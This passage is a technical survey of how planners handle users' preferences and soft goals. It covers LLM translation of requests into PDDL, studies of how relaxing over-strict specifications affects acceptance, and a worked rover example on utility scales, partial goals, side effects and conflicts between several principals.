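A system can also lose information about how important each requirement is when it translates a request for a planner. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, translate requests into PDDL and revise the result. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, June 2026) describes training small models such as Llama-3-8B to choose each revision step. It reuses the earlier system's prompts and prints them, including an instruction to encode preferences such as "avoid" and "would rather not" as hard constraints.

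Suppose a colleague would rather not meet before ten, but the only hour when everyone is free starts at nine. If the system translates this preference into a strict requirement, the planner reports that no meeting is possible, although the colleague would probably have agreed to nine.

The planner doesn't require this. The prompts allow action costs, so the system could use Keyder and Geffner's compilation, in which the planner incurs a cost to forgo a soft goal. But another prompt tells the model to eliminate "optional penalty payments", which include forgo actions. The instruction has a sensible purpose, because a model could otherwise let the planner violate a real constraint by accepting a penalty. But it makes no exception for constraints that started as preferences.

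The validator can't catch the mistake because it compares the plan with the translated problem rather than the user's words. The prompts don't show how often the models follow these instructions, or how many achievable requests become impossible as a result.

### Requests that exclude acceptable plans

Strict conditions can exclude plans that the user would gladly accept, even when another plan meets them all. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured this effect in 88 travel and 87 shopping requests in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (November 2026). An agent revises the conditions with a simulated user's help, and a separate planner then searches for a plan that meets the revised conditions. The researchers compare the agents' revisions with three fixed specifications.

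- The **empty specification** keeps the fixed parts of the request, such as the destination and dates, and drops every preference.
- The **initial specification** treats each stated preference as a strict condition.
- The **reference specification** adds one trade-off that the user would accept. For example, restaurants must have a rating of at least 3.8, or at least 3.3 if meals average under $30.

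Each simulated user has a hidden utility function, in which a strength in one respect can make up for a weakness in another. The user accepts any plan that is better than, or nearly as good as, the best one under the initial specification, unless it breaks a single non-negotiable condition. In a separate study, 20 people judged plans on behalf of travellers who were described to them. The majority agreed with the simulated user in 11 of 12 scenarios, and the vote was tied in the other.

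Because the researchers can compute which plans the user would accept, they can score a specification's recall and precision without running a planner. Recall is the share of acceptable plans that the specification allows, and precision is the share of allowed plans that are acceptable. Both give more weight to plans that the user would clearly accept or clearly reject. The table shows the travel results with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the planner. The four restricted methods also used it to revise the specification.

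| Specification | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Requests with an accepted plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.5 | 100 | 8 |
| Initial | 12.5 | 0.8 | 12 |
| Revised by asking about preferences | 14.7 | 9.6 | 22 |
| Revised without consulting the user | 6.9 | 22.9 | 19 |
| Revised by showing one excluded plan at a time | 14.2 | 43.6 | 35 |
| Revised by testing trade-offs with pairs of plans | 14.6 | 28.6 | 26 |
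| Revised by Kimi K3, free to choose its method | 25.9 | 31.6 | 44 |
| Reference | 26.5 | 53.8 | 55 |

One correct trade-off raised acceptance from 12 to 55 percent. Dropping every preference was worse than keeping them all, because it left the planner with too many unacceptable plans to choose from. The researchers also compared pairs of specifications for the same request where only one led to an accepted plan. In travel, the successful specification had a higher score combining precision and recall in 87 percent of pairs. In shopping, it did so in 75 percent of pairs with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the planner and 84 percent with GPT-6 Luna.

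In one request, a user asks for a three-day trip for two from Newark to Savannah on a budget of $1,400, with restaurants that list at most two cuisines on average and lodging rated at least 3.0. Only three of the 23 restaurants list two or fewer cuisines, and just 20 of about 7.4 million possible plans satisfy all the conditions. The user cares most about the cost of meals but doesn't mention it in the request. The reference specification allows up to six cuisines if meals average at most $56. Under it, 2,680 plans qualify, and the user would accept 81 percent of them.

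The agent that could only ask questions asked all ten it was allowed. It learned that the user preferred fewer cuisines, and it left the specification unchanged. The agent that showed plans outside the request learned that the user would accept three cuisines and a slightly higher price. It gradually relaxed both limits, and the planner found a plan for $1,514 that the user accepted. The agent never discovered that cheap meals were the user's reason for accepting more cuisines.

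A looser specification helps partly because the planner is limited. Gemini 3.6 Flash found none of the 20 plans that the initial specification allowed. An exact solver would have returned one of them, although the user would have accepted only seven of the 20.

The comparison also gives showing plans an advantage, because agents could ask about only one attribute at a time, either which direction the user preferred or how important that attribute was. They could not ask, for example, "Would you accept more cuisines if the meals were cheap?" When Gemini 3.6 Flash could combine questions, plans and its own checks, the user accepted the resulting plan in 31 to 36 percent of travel requests, about as often as when the model could only show excluded plans one at a time.

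## What the models assume about the principal's preferences

Even if the geologists have fully specified the weights by giving each goal a number, stating which goals are worth more or less together, and ranking whatever they could not score, the planner still relies on assumptions that come from its formulas, not from the geologists. The rover example can be used to test each assumption. The rover figures below are illustrations worked out from those formulas, not published results.

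### One scale for utility and cost

Net-benefit planning subtracts the plan's cost c(π) from the utility of its final state, u(s_π). As Domshlak and Mirkis note, this assumes that utilities and costs are comparable, so the size of the utilities matters as well as their ratios. If the geologists double every utility, to 16, 8, 4 and 14, the ratios stay the same. But the plan for Sample1 and Image1 now has a net benefit of 24 − 8 = 16, and the plan for all four goals has 42 − 18 = 24, so the rover achieves four goals instead of two. Raising every utility by just over 11 percent would be enough to change the rover's choice.

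A cost bound removes this problem. With 12 units of energy, doubling every utility raises the score of Sample1 and both images from 14 to 28, but it also doubles the score of every other subset, so the choice stays the same. However, the condition c(π) ≤ b assumes that the principal doesn't care how much energy the rover uses up to the bound, and that no utility can justify using more. With a bound of 15, the rover achieves a utility of 15. One more unit of energy would raise that to 19, but the model doesn't require the planner to report this.

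Each objective suits some principals. A delivery firm can measure both its income and its fuel in money. A fixed bound suits a resource that expires, such as telescope time. For principals in neither position, a planner can show the best utility at each level of cost:

| Energy used | 5 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best utility | 4 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 21 |

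The geologists can then see that going from 11 to 15 units adds only 1 to the utility, while the sixteenth unit adds 4, and they can choose a row of experiments without stating an exchange rate. Nguyen and colleagues similarly offer several plans when the trade-off is unknown.

Giving each action a single cost can also hide an exchange rate between resources. Benton describes this cost as the amount of time or resources the action consumes. If the rover is short of both daylight and energy, using one number per action means equating minutes with units of charge, even when total cost is bounded. Separate bounds for time and energy avoid this.

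### How wrong the weights can be

Few principals know their utilities exactly, so it matters how large an error would change the plan. With 12 units, the only serious alternative to Sample1 and both images is Image2 with Sample3. Both sets include Image2, so the choice would change only if Sample3 were worth more than Sample1 and Image1 together, which is 12. The geologists value Sample3 at 7. The table gives the values each goal could take without changing the choice, with the other three held fixed.

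| Goal | Stated utility | Bound of 12 | Bound of 15 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample1 | 8 | above 3 | above 6 | above 4 |
| Image1 | 4 | any positive value | below 5 | above 1 |
| Image2 | 2 | any positive value | below 3 | below 3 |
| Sample3 | 7 | below 12 | above 6 | below 8 |

How accurate the four values need to be depends on the bound. With 12 units, the plan is the same whether Sample3 is worth 6 or 9, but with 15 units, an error of slightly more than 1 in the value of Image1, Image2 or Sample3 changes the plan. A planner could use such thresholds to ask the geologists only about values that could affect the plan.

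Smaller errors can also add up. If Sample1 and Image1 are worth 2 less than stated and Sample3 is worth 2 more, the rival has the higher value at a bound of 12, by 11 to 10.

Adding the same amount to every goal's utility can also change which plan is chosen, because plans that achieve more goals gain more utility. At a bound of 15, raising each utility by 2 switches the choice from the two samples, which then total 19, to Sample1 and both images, which total 20. A committee that scores requests from 1 to 5 may therefore get a different plan from one that scores them from 0 to 4, even if both mean the same thing by their scores.

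### Whether part of a goal is better than none

A planner cannot tell from a request for four experiments whether the geologists would still want three. In the classical model, a plan succeeds only if it achieves every part of the goal, and Haddawy and Hanks present "some is better than none" as an extension of that model. They had shown in 1990 that choosing the plan most likely to achieve the whole goal always agrees with maximising expected utility only if utility has two levels, one for complete success and one for everything else. Turning a conjunction into soft goals adds levels in between, which are supplied by whoever converts the request if the principal has not specified them.

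Suppose the geologists want the two samples only to compare the sites, so the pair is worth 15 and either sample alone is worth nothing. With a bound of 12, a planner that still assigns the samples separate values of 8 and 7 takes Sample1 and both images, and counts a utility of 14. The true utility is 6, which the rover could have achieved by taking only the images, using 8 units instead of 11. The error is worse under net benefit, where the planner takes Sample1 and Image1 for a true net benefit of 4 − 8 = −4. The geologists would have been better off if the rover had stayed at location 0, and achieving all four goals would have given them a net benefit of 3.

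Whether part of a goal is useful can depend on why the principal wants it. *Towards Reasoning with Partial Goal Satisfaction in Intelligent Agents* (van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith, 2012) illustrates this with an accident at a chemical plant. A commander with ten officers must block three roads, evacuate two houses and search a forest. She has too few people, so she proposes leaving out the first road block. Headquarters refuses because people could enter the area again and would then need evacuating too. But if the team cannot finish searching the forest before dark, a partial search may still be worthwhile, since every person it brings to safety counts. Both tasks have several parts, and their form does not show that only the search can be cut short.

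Benton's planner SPUDS accepts terms for sets of goals, so the principal can correct the model by attaching the whole value to the pair of samples. The planner first needs the information that the samples belong together, and asking the principal a single question ("would you want one without the other?") is often enough to get it. Without an answer, it is more reasonable to treat goals as separable when they are requests from different astronomers than when they are parts of one person's task.

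### What it costs to leave a goal out

In Keyder and Geffner's compilation, a plan's cost is U, the total utility of all the goals, minus the plan's net benefit. As long as the list of goals is fixed, U is the same for every plan, so a reward of 8 for taking Sample1 provably leads to the same choice as a penalty of 8 for missing it. Treating the reward and the penalty as equivalent becomes an assumption about the principal when someone uses the scores for a purpose other than making that choice.

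One such purpose is to accept a plan that is nearly the best. The rover's lowest compiled cost is 17, for Sample1 and Image1, while the empty plan costs 21. A planner that guarantees a cost within 25 percent of the lowest may therefore return the empty plan, which forfeits the entire net benefit of 4. Keyder and Geffner compared planners by how often each found the best plan, because they thought absolute differences in quality meant little by themselves on most problems.

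The zero point also matters when a planner can decline requests. With 12 units, the rover cannot fit Sample3 into its best plan. If goals earn rewards, accepting the request for Sample3 leaves the score at 14. If unmet goals incur penalties, accepting it lowers the score by 7, so the planner should decline. Keyder and Geffner's equivalence does not cover this decision, because declining a request changes U.

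By default, the models also treat spoiling something the same as failing to improve it. Suppose the geologists value a clean rock surface at 2. A plan that covers a clean surface with dust loses 2, and so does a plan that leaves a dusty surface as it was, because the action for forgoing a goal requires only that the goal be false at the end. Many people would object more to the plan that spreads dust. The formalism can represent this preference, but only if the principal thinks to add a fact that records damage done by the rover and gives that fact its own penalty.

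### Goals met to some degree

A soft goal contributes either all of u(p) or nothing. Van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith replace this with a progress metric. A function φ gives the amount of progress in each state s, and a completion value a_min marks full success. The goal is

- complete, if φ(s) ≥ a_min;
- wholly unmet, if φ(s) is at the bottom of the scale;
- partly met, if φ(s) is in between.

A second function estimates the most progress the agent can still make with its current resources, such as the number of officers. If this estimate is below a_min, the agent can seek more resources or lower a_min, which the paper calls weakening the goal. An ordinary goal is the special case in which progress has only two values, true and false.

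The score for a partly achieved goal depends on the metric. In the chemical accident, one metric gives securing the area 20 if every road block is in place and guarded, 10 if all are in place but some lack a guard, and 0 otherwise. Another metric for the same goal gives 5 for each completed road block. If two of the three are complete, the first metric gives 0 and the second gives 10.

In *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022) developed ways to use a goal's resources and effects to compute how complete it is. They think classifying goals only as complete or incomplete is too coarse for an agent that must decide what to work on next. When two goals conflict, for example, the agent might continue with the one nearer completion.

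However, a plan can make progress toward a goal without achieving anything of value. In an example from Haddawy and Hanks, delivering three tons of rocks is better than delivering two, but delivering less than two tons is useless, even though one and a half tons is half of the full delivery.

In the rover example, the best plan can depend on the value of a partly achieved goal. With 10 units of energy, the rover's best plan is Sample1 and Image1, which is worth 12 and leaves 2 units unused. Suppose it can stop drilling after 2 units of energy instead of 3 and bring back a shorter core. It can then also reach location 2 and take Image2, using all 10 units. If the short core is worth 7, the new plan is worth 13 and is better than the original. If the core's value is proportional to its length, it is worth about 5.3, and the new plan is worth only 11.3. The planner needs the geologists' valuation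 of the short core because its length is not enough to determine its value.

The same applies when a system decides how far to relax a request. *Ontology-Mediated Neurosymbolic Constraint Acquisition from Multiple Stakeholders* (Bischof, Kainz and Valerio, 2026) outlines a mostly unbuilt design for a business park whose car chargers share limited power. When many vehicles charge at once, the scheduler gives an 80 percent charge to an owner who asked for a full battery by 16:00. That may be enough for someone with a short drive home but useless to someone who needs a full battery to reach the next charger.

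For many goals, it is enough to distinguish achieved from not achieved. The rover, for example, either has a usable image or does not. Where degrees of achievement matter, planners can represent them as separate goals or penalties, but the principal must then supply more numbers.

### Whatever has no number

The sum u(s) = Σ u(p) runs only over the listed soft goals, so every other fact has a utility of zero. Haddawy and Hanks make the related point that evaluating a plan by a symbolic goal ignores every attribute the goal doesn't mention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that an objective covering one aspect of the environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest, so an agent might cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. That paper discusses reinforcement learning agents, but *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* argues that incomplete objectives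 may also become an important problem for symbolic planners.

Suppose the road from location 1 to location 2 crosses a patch of sediment that another team wants to study undisturbed, and that damaging it would count as a loss of 3 on the geologists' scale. At a bound of 12, the planner sends the rover across it to gain 2 for Image2. If the formula included the damage, that plan would score 14 − 3 = 11, so the rover would stop after Sample1 and Image1, which score 12.

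A principal who foresees the damage can forbid it. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies conditions that must stay false throughout a plan. The planner learns during the search which states inevitably lead to such a condition, so it can abandon them early. In large experiments, the paper's techniques often did better than translating the condition into an ordinary planning problem. But an avoid condition is as strict as a hard goal, and the principal still has to list it.

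Other methods do without a list. One option is to penalise any change to the environment. For the rover, a simple version would penalise tracks in ordinary sand as well as in the sediment, and the hole left by each sample the geologists asked for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which describes this option, also notes that an agent trying to minimise all change would resist natural changes and the actions of others.

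*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead proposes rewarding an agent for remaining able to perform tasks that it might receive later. Designers then don't have to define each side effect, but they do have to choose which future tasks are likely. If they leave out a sediment study, the agent still loses no reward for leaving tracks. The paper suggests learning the range of tasks from human feedback.

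A rover could also keep all its own options open while ruining the site for another team. *Be Considerate* (2021) criticises methods that consider only the agent's own future abilities, and proposes that an agent weigh its effects on the wellbeing and agency of others. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues apply a similar idea to symbolic planning. They define side effects by how a plan affects other agents' agency, and compile the problem so that an ordinary cost-minimising planner can find plans that minimise those effects. This would work for the sediment if the planning problem included the other team and what it might want to do there.

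A planner can also miss good outcomes because it assigns no value to unlisted facts. Sample3 is too far away to combine with Sample1 on 12 units. If a rock at location 2 would serve the geologists as well as Sample3, a sample from it would also be worth 7. The rover could collect it with Sample1 for exactly 12 units and a utility of 15, one more than its present best, but it does not because nobody listed that rock. The method that Pozanco and colleagues describe for generating goals during execution might find such a substitute if it correctly predicted what the geologists would accept.

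### More than one principal

The formulas contain one utility function, but the people affected by a plan may disagree about what it is worth, as the researchers in Eifler and Hoffmann's mission control centre might. The simplest way to fit several people into the model is to add up their utilities. Here are two ways the utilities of two geologists, Ana and Ben, could add up to the rover's usual numbers.

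| | Sample1 | Image1 | Image2 | Sample3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: Ana | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 1: Ben | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Case 2: Ana | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Case 2: Ben | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| **Total in either case** | **8** | **4** | **2** | **7** |

At a bound of 12, the planner chooses Sample1 and both images in both cases, for a total of 14. In the first case, Ana gets everything she wanted, worth 12, and Ben gets 2 out of a possible 9. In the second, each geologist gets 7, and they have no reason to disagree. Because the totals are identical, the planner cannot detect the conflict in the first case.

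Ben can also change the outcome by exaggerating. If he reports that Sample3 is worth 13, Image2 and Sample3 together score 15, and the planner chooses them over the other plan. His own utility rises from 2 to 9, while the true total falls from 14 to 9. If Ana then inflates the value of Sample1, the sum no longer measures what either of them wants. Bischof, Kainz and Valerio recognise this risk in their charging system, because its users are self-interested, and leave open how to compare priorities across groups.

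Giving each person the same number of points limits exaggeration. If Ana and Ben have 10 each and Ana divides hers between Sample1 and Image1, Ben can at best tie by putting all of his on Sample3. But this method assumes that everyone has an equal claim. In the business park, the operator's need to keep the grid stable outranks one driver's wish for a full battery, so Bischof and colleagues use priorities. Priorities can settle a conflict between the operator and a driver, but two drivers with the same priority still compete for the same power.

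The planner could also use a different rule for combining utilities. With 13 units of energy, maximising the total still gives Ana everything and Ben 22 percent of what he wanted. A rule that maximises the smaller of the two percentages selects Image1 and Sample3, which gives Ana 33 percent and Ben 78 percent but lowers the total from 14 to 11. Choosing between these rules means deciding how much total utility to give up for a more even division, and neither geologist's weights contain that information.

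A planner can at least keep the conflict visible by storing each person's utilities separately. Checking requests one at a time does not reveal it. The first check in the charging system tests each request only against fixed limits, so it catches a request to charge 90 kilowatt-hours into a battery that holds 60. It deliberately does not compare drivers' preferences, so their competition appears only when the scheduler runs. For the rover at a bound of 12, the two minimal correction sets already show who would lose from each choice in the first case. Dropping Sample3 reduces only Ben's utility, by 7, and dropping Sample1 and Image1 reduces only Ana's, by 12.
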